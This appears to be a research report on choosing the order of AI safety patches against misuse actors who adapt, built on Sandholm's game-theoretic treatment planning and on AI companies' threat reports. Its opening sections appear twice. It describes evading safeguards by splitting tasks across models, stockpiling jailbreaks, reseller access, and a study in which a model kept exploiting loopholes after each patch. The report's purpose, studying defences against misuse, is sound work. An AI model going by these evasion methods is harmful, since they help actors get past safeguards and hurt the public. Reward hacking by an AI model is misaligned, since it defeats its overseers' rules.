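# Choosing the order of safety patches when misuse actors adapt to each one

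## The problem and where the idea came from

Companies that develop AI systems such as ChatGPT forbid certain uses, including help with fraud, breaking into computer networks and making weapons. A *misuse actor* is a person or group that tries to get harmful help from an AI system against its developer's rules. An *attack method* is a way of getting that help, for example a prompt that presents the request as part of a story, or a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to something harmful. A *patch* is any change by the developer that makes some attack methods less rewarding, such as further safety training, a filter, an identity check on accounts or a limit on the tools the system may use.

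After a patch, misuse actors try another method. Developers usually respond with *reactive repair*, in which they find the new method, patch it, and wait for the next one. A developer who could predict which methods people will try after each patch might do better by choosing the order, because the first patch partly determines which methods people are using when the later patches arrive. A *patch sequence* is the series of patches that a developer deploys, in order. The developer may fix the sequence in advance or choose each patch based on what it has observed so far.

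This report divides time into rounds. In each round, the developer patches first. The actors then keep their method or switch to another one they can use. Some methods may be unavailable to them because they lack the skills, money or accounts. Finally, the actors gain whatever their method now yields, and other people suffer the harm. The report uses the actors' gain as a proxy for that harm, although the two can differ.

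### Greedy and strategic actors

A *greedy*, or myopic, actor switches to whichever reachable method benefits it most now and ignores later patches. A *strategic* actor also considers future patches or models when choosing a method. The two differ in *lookahead*, the number of future steps an actor considers.

An invented case shows why the order of patches matters. All actors use method A, which is worth 10 a round to them. From A they can move to B, worth 7, or C, worth 6. B leads to E, worth 8, and C leads to D, worth 1. Each move takes one round, and actors can also go back the way they came. The developer can deploy one patch a round and has patches that make A, B and C worthless, but none for D or E.

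| Order of patches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive: A, then B | move to B, 7 | move to E, 8 | stay at E, 8 | stay at E, 8 | 31 |
| Planned: B, then A, then C | stay at A, 10 | move to C, 6 | move to D, 1 | stay at D, 1 | 18 |

The planned order looks foolish in the first round because the developer patches a method that nobody is using and leaves A, the popular one, open. But once the developer patches A, C is the best method still within reach, so the actors switch to it. C is a *trap*, meaning a state that greedy actors enter willingly and in which a later patch leaves them with little to gain.

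A strategic actor would anticipate this. After the patch on A, she would move to B and gain nothing there for a round, because B still leads to E, and she would finish with a total of 26. Greedy actors never take this route because B's immediate payoff is lower than C's.

In computer security, "trap" can also mean a decoy. *HoneyTrap* (2026) is a defence that uses decoys to deceive people who try to persuade a model to drop its safeguards. A trap that actors reach through the order of patches needs no deception, because method C does work when they get to it.

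### Sandholm's proposal for diseases

The idea comes from a computer scientist's work on medical treatment. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on algorithms for games such as poker, proposed it in a short paper, *Steering Evolution Strategically* (2015), and called it a "wild idea". Viruses and tumours change under treatment and can become resistant, so a drug that works today may fail in a year. Sandholm asked whether doctors could use that change to push a disease towards a form they can treat.

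He proposed modelling treatment as a game with many stages between a treater and a disease. The treater's moves include drugs, mixtures of drugs, surgery and diagnostic tests. The disease's moves are the ways it can change, such as the most likely mutations at the most likely sites of HIV. Chance moves represent randomness in the patient's state and errors in tests, and the treater often does not know the disease's exact state. The payoffs can reflect the patient's health, how virulent or contagious the disease has become, how easily a drug could attack it in its present state, and what the treatment costs. Solving the game gives a contingency plan for what the treater should do after each possible course of events.

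One way to solve it is to assume that the disease always changes in the way that is worst for the treater, and to choose the plan that limits harm most under that assumption, called a *worst-case plan*. Sandholm valued it as a safe baseline. It needs no statistics on how the disease behaves, and if the disease changes in a less harmful way, the treater can only benefit.

Sandholm also thought the worst-case plan could be too cautious, because a virus does not plan. In his words, "Evolution is myopic: it does not look ahead in the game tree." Selection favours the variants that do best under the current drug, however the next drug will affect them. A treater can therefore use *opponent exploitation*, departing from the worst-case plan to take advantage of a predictable weakness in the opponent. Sandholm listed several techniques for this, some of which limit the loss if the prediction is wrong.

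He wrote that most treatment is myopic too, because the doctor picks whatever improves the patient's health now and so gives up the one advantage a planner has over evolution. A computed plan might instead make the patient worse for a while to prepare for a later, highly effective treatment. Doctors already make short plans of this kind by hand. In radiosensitisation, they give a drug to make the tumour more vulnerable to the radiation that follows. He expected computed plans to be much longer and more intricate.

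A tumour contains many kinds of cells, and one patient can carry many strains of HIV, so Sandholm suggested letting each cell type or strain follow its own path through a graph of possible states and recording the share of the population at each state. Different strains could then end up in different traps. He reported no experiments. His list of future work included fitting the game to a real disease and testing the resulting plans in a laboratory.

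### What carries over to people

Much of the treatment problem carries over easily to safety patches. The developer corresponds to the treater, patches to drugs, and account monitoring to diagnostic tests. The picture of strands spread over a graph suits misuse actors well, because different groups use different methods at any one time and have different moves available. Patching reactively is like treating whatever symptom shows today.

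Accepting a temporary worsening is harder to justify with safety patches than with medical treatment. In Sandholm's plan for a single patient, the same person gets worse and later recovers. When a developer leaves method A open for another round, the people harmed in that round may not be the ones the plan later protects.

The larger difficulty is the assumption that misuse actors are greedy. Natural selection cannot look ahead in any disease, but people can, and only observation can settle how many do. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) developed a general theory of playing against an opponent who sees only a few moves ahead, with both people and diseases in mind. In their terms, a greedy actor has lookahead 1, meaning she scores the positions one move away and nothing beyond them. They thought this a reasonable model of "simpleminded" adversaries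 in security, such as passengers who dodge fares.

Kroer and Sandholm also warned that the planner has to know how the opponent scores positions, and that the opponent can exploit a planner who gets this wrong. They worried little about this with myopic opponents, and even less when there were several, because exploiting the planner's mistakes might take coordination. I expect misuse actors to coordinate more easily than fare dodgers.

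## The problem and where the idea came from

Companies that develop AI systems such as ChatGPT forbid certain uses of them, such as getting help with fraud, breaking into computer networks or making weapons. A *misuse actor* is a person or group that tries to get harmful help from an AI system against its developer's rules. An *attack method* is a way of getting that help, such as a prompt that presents the request as part of a story, or a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to something harmful. Developers respond with *patches*, meaning any changes that make some methods less rewarding, such as further safety training, a filter, an identity check on accounts or a limit on the tools the system may use.

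After a patch, misuse actors try another method. Developers usually respond with *reactive repair*, in which they find the new method, patch it, and wait for the next one. A developer who could predict which methods people will switch to after each patch might do better by choosing the order of the patches, because what the developer patches first partly determines which methods people are using when later patches arrive. A *patch sequence* is the ordered series of patches a developer deploys. The developer may fix the sequence in advance or choose each patch based on what it has observed so far.

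We can divide time into rounds. In each round, the developer patches first. The actors then keep their method or switch to another one they can use; some methods require skills, money or accounts that they don't have. Finally, the actors gain whatever their method now yields, and other people suffer the harm. We use the actors' gain as a proxy for that harm, although the two can differ.

### Greedy and strategic actors

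A *greedy*, or myopic, actor adapts by moving to whichever reachable method is most rewarding now, ignoring later patches. A *strategic* actor takes future patches or future models into account when choosing a method. The two differ in *lookahead*, the number of future steps an actor considers.

An invented example shows why the order of patches matters. All actors use method A, which is worth 10 a round to them. From A they can move to B, worth 7, or C, worth 6. From B they can move to E, worth 8, and from C to D, worth 1. Each move takes one round and can be reversed. The developer can deploy one patch a round and has patches that make A, B and C worthless, but none for D or E.

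| Order of patches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive: A, then B | move to B, 7 | move to E, 8 | stay at E, 8 | stay at E, 8 | 31 |
| Planned: B, then A, then C | stay at A, 10 | move to C, 6 | move to D, 1 | stay at D, 1 | 18 |

In the first round, the planned order looks foolish because the developer patches a method that nobody is using and leaves the popular one open. When the developer later patches A, C is the best method left within reach, so the actors switch to it. C is a *trap*, meaning a state that greedy actors enter willingly and in which a later patch leaves them with little to gain.

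A strategic actor would anticipate this. After the patch on A, she would move to B because it still leads to E, even though she would gain nothing at B for a round, and she would finish with 26. Greedy actors never move to B, because C gives them more right away.

In computer security, "trap" can also mean a decoy. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses decoys to deceive people who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. A trap reached through the order of patches needs no deception, because method C really works when the actors arrive.

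### Sandholm's proposal for diseases

The idea comes from *Steering Evolution Strategically* (2015), a short paper by Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on algorithms for games such as poker. Sandholm, who called it a "wild idea", started from the problem of drug resistance. Viruses and tumours change under treatment, so a drug that works today may later fail. He asked whether doctors could use that change to push a disease towards a form they can treat.

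He proposed modelling treatment as a multi-stage game between a treater and a disease. The treater's moves include drugs, mixtures of drugs, surgery and diagnostic tests. The disease's moves are the ways it can change, such as the most likely mutations at the most likely sites of HIV. Chance moves represent randomness in the patient's state and errors in tests, and the treater often does not know exactly which state the disease is in. The payoffs can reflect the patient's health, how virulent or contagious the disease has become, how easily a drug could attack it in its present state, and what the treatment costs. Solving the game produces a contingency plan that covers every possible course of events.

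One way to solve it is to assume that the disease always changes in the way that is worst for the treater. This gives a *worst-case plan*, the plan that limits harm most when the opponent responds as damagingly as possible. Sandholm valued it as a safe baseline. It needs no statistics on how the disease behaves, and if the disease changes in a less harmful way, the treater can only benefit.

Sandholm also thought that planning for the worst case could be too cautious against a virus, because "Evolution is myopic: it does not look ahead in the game tree." Selection favours the variants that do best under the present drug, whatever the next drug will do to them. Someone planning treatment can therefore use *opponent exploitation*, which means departing from the worst-case plan to take advantage of a predictable weakness in the opponent. Sandholm listed several techniques for this, some of which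 limit the loss if the prediction is wrong.

Sandholm wrote that most treatment is myopic too, because the doctor picks whatever improves the patient's health now and so gives up the one advantage a planner has over evolution. A computed plan might instead make the patient worse for a while to prepare for a later, highly effective treatment. Doctors already make short plans with several stages by hand. In radiosensitisation, for instance, they give a drug that makes the tumour more vulnerable to the radiation that follows. Sandholm had much longer and more intricate plans in mind.

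A tumour contains many kinds of cells, and one patient can carry many strands of HIV. For such cases he suggested letting each strand follow its own path through a graph of possible states and recording the share of the population at each point. Different strands could then end up in different traps. He reported no experiments. His list of future work included fitting the game to a real disease and testing the resulting plans in a laboratory.

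### What carries over to people

Much of this carries over easily. The developer replaces the treater, patches replace drugs, and account monitoring replaces diagnostic tests. Reactive repair corresponds to treating whatever symptom shows today. Misuse actors fit the picture of strands spread over a graph well, since different groups use different methods at any one time and have different moves available.

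The idea of accepting a temporary worsening carries over less well from medicine to safety patches. In a plan for a single patient, the same person gets worse and later recovers. When a developer leaves method A open for another round, the victims of that round may not be the people the plan later protects.

The larger difficulty is the assumption that misuse actors are greedy. Diseases evolve by selection, which cannot look ahead, but people can, and we can only learn how many do by observing them. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) developed a general theory of playing against an opponent who sees only a few moves ahead, with both people and diseases in mind. In their terms, a greedy actor has lookahead 1, meaning she scores only the positions one move away. They thought this a reasonable model of "simpleminded" adversaries in security, such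 as passengers who dodge fares.

Kroer and Sandholm also warned that the planner has to know how the opponent scores positions, and that the opponent can exploit a planner who gets this wrong. They did not expect myopic opponents to manage this, and thought it even less likely with several opponents, who might have to coordinate. Misuse actors are a harder case than fare dodgers here because they can compare notes online.

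They may also have a good reason to wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from 2026, works through the choice facing someone who has found a strong jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Using it now makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch. Saving it means using it later on a more capable model. In the post's toy model, the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every $h$ months, and its value rises by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes $\tau$ months. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is then

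$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

and it peaks at $\Delta^* = \max(0,\; h/\ln 2 - \tau)$. The post takes a doubling time of roughly 4.3 months from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. At that pace, waiting pays as soon as the half-life exceeds about three months, and for a jailbreak with a half-life of a year the best delay is about thirteen months. None of this is data on what anyone does. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling, and offers that as an opinion.

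The limited evidence on observed attacks suggests less sophistication. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations on a range of text measures, both in specialised jailbreaking communities and among general users. Their complexity also stayed stable over time, which is evidence against an escalating arms race. These findings reveal little about foresight, though, because a simple prompt can be part of a patient plan, and a sample of conversations can't include a jailbreak that someone is saving for next year's model.

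Those communities also matter because their members can copy each other. Suppose that in the invented case one actor finds her way to E and posts instructions. Everyone stuck at D may now be able to jump directly to E, and the developer's map of who can reach what is suddenly out of date.

Misuse actors can also respond to a patch by moving to another method, model or provider, which is called *displacement*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of actors who appeared to use several AI models. One was a returning influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. A developer that watches only its own logs could easily mistake displacement to a competitor for a trap that worked.

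### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers have long worried about how an AI system itself, rather than a person misusing it, might adapt to a patch. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the argument. Suppose a system rates X as its best option, and its programmers add a penalty that they think excludes everything like X. The next-best option may well be some X′ that resembles X as closely as possible without triggering the penalty.

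In the entry's story, programmers build a system to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalise heroin, and after its next gain in intelligence the system chooses cocaine instead. When they penalise the known drugs, it starts researching a new one. Some patches later, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

The argument assumes a search for whatever serves a goal, in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the close alternatives to a banned option. In tic-tac-toe, one can ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job, but one can't check every alternative with drugs or prompts. The entry also notes that people who obey only the letter of the law often switch to a close alternative once a profitable practice becomes illegal, so the argument covers misuse actors too. In a comment on the entry, the alignment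 researcher Paul Christiano replied that "maximise X, minus a list of bad solutions" looked so plainly doomed that nobody was likely to build such a system. That may be right about AI design, but it doesn't address misuse actors, because the developer did not design them.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) produced this pattern in simulation in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to train a language model on 72 simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the training loop added a rule against it to the model's instructions, and any later plan that broke a rule received no reward. They repeated this for 100 iterations in five of the systems. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of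 the patches banned only the visible form of an exploit, so later plans often used the same mechanism with different wording.

Some of those later plans scored low, so the number of loopholes is a poor measure of harm. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, because another language model simulated society and scored the plans. The experiment tested reactive repair, with loopholes patched in the order the model found them.

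Steering starts from the same observation. Arbital's entry treats the move from X to X′ as the failure, while a developer who steers tries to use that move by arranging in advance which method will be next best after the patch. This takes far more knowledge. The nearest-unblocked argument only requires that some good neighbour exists, but the developer has to know which neighbours exist, how much misuse actors would gain from each, and who can reach them. According to Arbital's entry, it is doubtful that anyone can draw up such a list in this kind of domain.

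### Published tests

Searches in October 2026 found no published test of a planned patch sequence against AI misuse actors. They could have missed a paper that describes the idea in other words, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it.

The nearest formal work on repeated patching is Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). They consider a fixed list of $N$ possible attacks, where each open attack has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of being discovered in every round. If every repair works and earlier protection lasts, the expected number of rounds to close the whole list is at most $N/\varepsilon$. They assume that protection lasts, but note that further training can weaken a model's safeguards. *Retention* means that a patch keeps working after later patches and model updates, and a planned sequence depends heavily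 on it. In the invented case, if the patch on B lapses before round 2, the actors still move from A to B and then to E.

Majumdar and Chavan then add a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other sees this and responds. The defender commits to how much to spend on discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. Neither decision concerns the order of patches.

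Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, plan a sequence of replies within one conversation. In their example, a model responds to a suspicious role-play prompt by steering the user to a safer topic. This avoids an immediate failure but lets the attacker ask a follow-up question that leads to the harmful answer a turn later. The reply that looks safe now can be the wrong one, which is the same complaint Sandholm had about doctors. However, their attacker chooses the best response over the whole remaining conversation, so the defender can't take advantage of a short-sighted attacker.

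## Mapping attack methods and the moves between them

In the invented case with methods A to E, the developer knew every method, what it was worth and which methods actors could move to from it. A real developer has to find all of this out before it can plan the order of its patches.

### Methods, payoffs and costs

Thousands of different prompts may amount to a single method. A sensible rule is to group attacks by which patches stop them. If the same filter stops two prompts, they count as one method, and a prompt that gets past the filter counts as another. With a much finer list of methods, the developer would see too few people using each one to learn what they try next.

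The list should also include "use another provider", "use an open-weight model" and "give up". If it covers only methods that use the developer's own model, the calculation will count everyone who abandons one method as switching to another on that model, even those who stop using it. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machine, where the original developer can't ban them or add a filter.

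The table gives such a list for a hypothetical developer whose model is vulnerable to two attack methods, K and L. The developer has just deployed a patch that makes K worthless.

| Method | Worth before the patch | Worth after the patch | What moving there from K takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, on the developer's model | 10 | 0 | nothing |
| L, on the developer's model | 7 | 7 | some practice |
| Another provider | 6 | 6 | a new account |
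| An open-weight model | 5 | 5 | computing power and the skill to set it up |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Let $u_i(D)$ be the payoff of method $i$ while the patches in set $D$ are in force. The developer could estimate it by paying testers to try each method on the patched model and scoring the help they get. The testers must be free to change their approach, because defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are against people who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

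Let $c_{ij}$ be the total skill, money and time an actor needs to move from method $j$ to method $i$, converted into the same units as the payoff. If the actor can't make the move, $c_{ij}$ is infinite. A greedy actor using method $j$ chooses the method $i$ with the largest $u_i(D) - c_{ij}$.

Set-up costs deter greedy actors more than patient ones. Suppose an open-weight model costs 6 to set up and yields 5 a round, and the only alternative is to give up. A greedy actor, who looks only one round ahead, expects a loss of 1 and gives up. An actor who looks two rounds ahead expects a gain of 4 and sets the model up. A developer who wrongly assumes its actors are greedy will underestimate how many of them move to the open-weight model.

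Evidence about which moves are possible is patchy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model the company had not yet released, and failed at all of them. A developer is unlikely to get stronger grounds for treating a move as impossible. Released models are much easier to access. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, yet actors there reached Claude through resellers and disguised connections. One reseller silently passed buyers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

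### A population on the map

To follow many actors at once, the developer tracks shares of the population. Let $x(t)$ be a column of numbers giving the share of actors at each method at the end of round $t$. The shares add up to 1, and they change according to

$$x(t+1) = P(D)\,x(t).$$

Here $D$ is the set of patches in force during round $t+1$, and $P(D)$ is a matrix with one row and one column for each method. The entry $P_{ij}(D)$, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the share of actors at method $j$ who move to method $i$. The diagonal entries are the shares who stay. Each column adds up to 1 because every actor either stays or moves to another method.

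If all actors were greedy and had the same skills, costs and information, each column would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Fractions appear because actors differ in which methods they can reach and how soon they notice a patch.

Suppose that before the patch on K, 60 per cent of actors use K, 20 per cent use L, 10 per cent use another provider, 5 per cent use an open-weight model and 5 per cent have given up. With the methods in the same order as in the table, one update might look like this:

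$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.12\\ 0.43\\ 0.23\\ 0.11\\ 0.11 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}
0.2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0.4 & 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0\\
0.2 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 & 0\\
0.1 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\
0.1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1
\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.60\\ 0.20\\ 0.10\\ 0.05\\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The left-hand column of the matrix describes the actors who were using K. A fifth of them keep trying it, two fifths switch to L, a fifth go to another provider, a tenth set up an open-weight model and a tenth give up. Meanwhile a tenth of L's users lose their accounts and go to another provider, and a tenth of those at other providers come over to L because it pays better. The new share at L is therefore

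$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.43.$$

Multiplying the shares by the payoffs gives the average actor's gain per round. Before the patch, this was 8.25, of which 7.40 came from the developer's own model. After the patch, it was 4.94, of which 3.01 came from that model. The developer can easily overrate its patch because it sees actors' gains on its own platform fall by 59 per cent, while their total gain falls by only 40 per cent.

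The update assumes that an actor's next move depends only on their current method and the patches in force. But history can matter too, since someone who once set up an open-weight model can return to it with less effort than a newcomer would need to start. The developer can account for this by splitting a method into two states, one for actors who have the set-up and one for those who don't, though this makes the list longer. The update also assumes that actors decide independently, which is false when they copy each other.

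A complete map would be very large. With $m$ methods, each matrix has $m(m-1)$ numbers to estimate, because the last entry in each column follows from the rest. With $k$ patches, there are $2^k$ possible sets of patches, each with its own matrix. Twelve methods and ten patches already give $132 \times 1{,}024 = 135{,}168$ numbers to estimate.

A developer will see at most a few of those sets in force. For the rest, it has to calculate $P(D)$ from payoffs and costs by working out which method each kind of actor would choose. Its forecasts for patches it has not yet tried therefore depend on the assumption that actors are greedy, even if it has measured everything else well.

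### Estimating the moves

For patches already in force, the simplest estimate is a count. After a patch or a round of bans, the developer's investigators look for the same people again, matching accounts by payment details, shared infrastructure or working habits. If $N_{ij}$ of the actors last seen at method $j$ turn up at method $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{kj}}.$$

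The developer's logs record moves within its platform. Abuse reports and tips from other companies reveal some of the moves away from it. For example, Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Moves to a downloaded model leave almost no trace in anyone's records.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so counting accounts would count that person 29 times. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, who would all be counted as one actor.

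Undetected actors distort the estimate further, because some methods are easier to detect than others. Suppose 50 actors move from K to L and another 50 move from K to a method that is harder to detect. If the developer detects 80 per cent of the actors using L and 20 per cent of the others, it sees 40 and 10, and concludes that four in five chose L. It may then patch L next and leave the other method unpatched.

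Published data on bans have a similar slant. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts, but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The analysis therefore misses actors who left little evidence, and they may well be the most skilled at moving between methods.

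Anthropic found those accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation. A developer with both channels can estimate how many accounts they both missed, using a formula that ecologists apply to animals they catch, mark and release. If the automated system finds 60 accounts, investigators find 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is $60 \times 30 / 20 = 90$, of which the developer has seen 70. This works only if the two channels are independent. But careless actors probably end up on both lists and careful ones on neither, so the true total is likely higher.

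New entrants cause a different error. To allow for them, the developer can work with numbers of actors instead of shares:

$$n(t+1) = P(D)\,n(t) + e(t),$$

where $n(t)$ is the number at each method and $e(t)$ is the number of newcomers who start there. A newcomer who begins with L the week after a patch on K is easily mistaken for someone whom the patch drove out of K. The reverse mistake also happens. If a banned actor comes back and nobody recognises her, the developer counts one person who gave up and one newcomer, and its bans look more effective than they were.

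Moves are also hard to explain when several causes act at once. Patches, new models and rivals' releases often arrive within weeks of one another. Anthropic describes a researcher working on bird flu who started using its Haiku 4.5 model after the company withdrew Sonnet 4. In a log this looks like any other move, although no patch seems to have caused it. A developer could isolate a patch's effect by deploying it to a random half of its accounts first and comparing the two halves, but someone with 29 accounts would soon find the unpatched half.

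### What actors did after a ban or a block

The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 describe several moves in some detail. Almost everything in them is the company's own account, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also says it picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones. The reports can therefore establish that a move happens, but nobody could use them to fill in the numbers in $P$.

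In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus that infects people. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks carrying the traffic. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform using new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also rerouted the platform's biology requests to other, more permissive models.

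So the same operator returned to Claude for programming while keeping the blocked requests away from it. A map that assigns each actor only one method can't represent this. The developer would have to track tasks instead of actors, or add a state for using both models.

Another group needed even less time to recover. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. This practice is called *distillation*, and Anthropic treats it as misuse when covert and unauthorised. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operators had apparently done most of the work of moving before the ban.

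The published case closest to a textbook greedy move involves Zhipu, another Chinese AI company. In 2026, before releasing GLM 5.3, its staff tried to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Safeguards spoiled the results, so the staff gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model. Anthropic says they did so expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Because Opus 4.6 is also an Anthropic model, the case shows that a developer's list of methods has to include its own less protected models.

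The case of the bird-flu researcher combines observation and inference. Anthropic observed thousands of messages over several weeks, all on its weakest class of models. It inferred that its filters had kept the researcher off the stronger ones, and estimated that the help was limited and mostly clerical. If that is right, the case somewhat resembles a trap, since the researcher spent weeks on a method that yielded little. But the researcher may have been using other companies' models at the same time.

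OpenAI's evidence is more indirect. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had it edit internal status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports are good evidence that the refusal did not stop the campaign, but OpenAI did not see what the planners used instead.

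In October 2025, OpenAI also attributed two influence operations to the same actor, one that it had disrupted in 2024 and one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's ban displaced the actor to Claude, because the actor may have used both companies' models from the start. The Kenyan case is ambiguous for the same reason.

Some apparent evidence of moves is only a forecast. After banning the 29 accounts in Bangladesh, Anthropic wrote that it expected the person behind them to try to open new ones. That is a reasonable guess, but it should not be counted as a move.

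These cases also differ greatly in speed. In one involving Chinese police surveillance, Claude refused a request and the user got a usable answer by prompting it again. Bans delay people for longer, perhaps days or weeks. A developer who divides time into weekly rounds will therefore miss most moves that follow a refusal. If the rounds are hourly, the developer will mistake a banned actor's pause for giving up.

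### Beyond the developer's reach

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended the design work but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on a language model on the customer's own premises. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons had also built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned the group.

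In the model, an actor's gain from a method ends when she leaves it, but these actors took a product with them. For such tasks, a developer has to count the product's whole future value as a gain in the round when the actor completes it. Leaving a method open for an extra round, as the planned order in the invented case does with method A, is therefore much more dangerous.

Actors can also switch to an open-weight model, and this option improves over time. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed models by $L$ months. If an actor could gain $v(t)$ at time $t$ from the best closed model with no safeguards, an open-weight model yields about $v(t-L)$. Even perfect patches can't reduce the gains of an actor who can run such a model much below that level. If a harmful task requires a minimum ability, perfect patches delay it by $L$ months.

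The same reasoning limits how long a trap can last. Suppose greedy actors are in a trap worth 1 unit a round. An open-weight model is worth nothing to them now, after costs, but its value rises by half a unit a month. In the third month it becomes the better option, and they start to leave even though the developer has changed nothing.

The relevant lag is the lag on the harmful task itself. General benchmarks may give a different figure, since a model can lag far behind in one skill and barely at all in another. Cases like the one in Mali show that people use local models for harmful work, but not how much quality they lose by doing so.

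Not everyone who could use a local model does so. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. They had to disguise their location to reach it, although OpenAI had found earlier that Chinese influence work emphasises locally run Chinese models. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose ChatGPT. Writing quality, habit or convenience would explain the choice equally well, and each would imply a different response to the next patch.

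Distillation may shorten the lag. Anthropic says its own research found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when few of the answers concern dangerous subjects, and that the stronger model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, so its claims call for some caution. But if it is right, and a company that distils Claude then publishes an open-weight model, that company's success gives all the other actors more reason to leave.

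An actor who wants a closed model's abilities may not need to get past its safeguards. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that refuses less. The capable model handled only the harmless parts. On one kind of task, the best-known pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3 per cent alone. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and another language model graded the results, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

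The map has to treat a combination of models as a separate method. Training the capable model to refuse more harmful requests does not make this method less rewarding, because that model never receives a harmful request. Jones and colleagues also found that success tended to rise with the quality of either model, so a release by any company can make the combination more rewarding.

Criminals already divide work between AI providers, though not always to get around refusals. In April 2026, Anthropic found an app studio in China running more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote the fake partners' messages, a small model from elsewhere suggested replies for paid workers to send, and an image model produced the profile pictures. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and alerted the other providers. Each provider could cut off only its own model, which the studio could then try to replace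 with the next-best one.

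## Computing the best order against greedy misuse actors

Once a developer has a map of methods, payoffs and moves, it can predict where greedy actors will go after any patch. This turns the game into a planning problem for one player. Sandholm suggested planning disease treatment the same way, if the treater trusts its model of the disease enough.

### Working backwards from the last round

The standard way to solve this problem is *dynamic programming*. The developer starts with the last round, where the choice is easy because nothing follows it, and finds the best patch for every situation it might be in. It then goes back one round and adds the harm of that round to the harm it already knows will follow. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

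Suppose all actors use the same method and have the same skills, and the developer deploys one patch in each of $T$ rounds. At the start of round $t$, the actors are at method $j$ and the patches in the set $D$ are in force. If the developer adds patch $a$, the set becomes $D' = D \cup \{a\}$, and the actors go to

$$g(j, D') = \arg\max_i \,\bigl[u_i(D') - c_{ij}\bigr].$$

As before, $u_i(D')$ is the payoff of method $i$ under those patches and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of moving from $j$ to $i$. Actors stay where they are unless a move makes them strictly better off. Let $V_t(j, D)$ be the smallest total gain to which the developer can hold the actors from round $t$ to the end. Then

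$$V_t(j, D) = \min_{a \notin D}\,\bigl[\,u_{g(j,D')}(D') + V_{t+1}\bigl(g(j,D'),\, D'\bigr)\bigr], \qquad V_{T+1} = 0.$$

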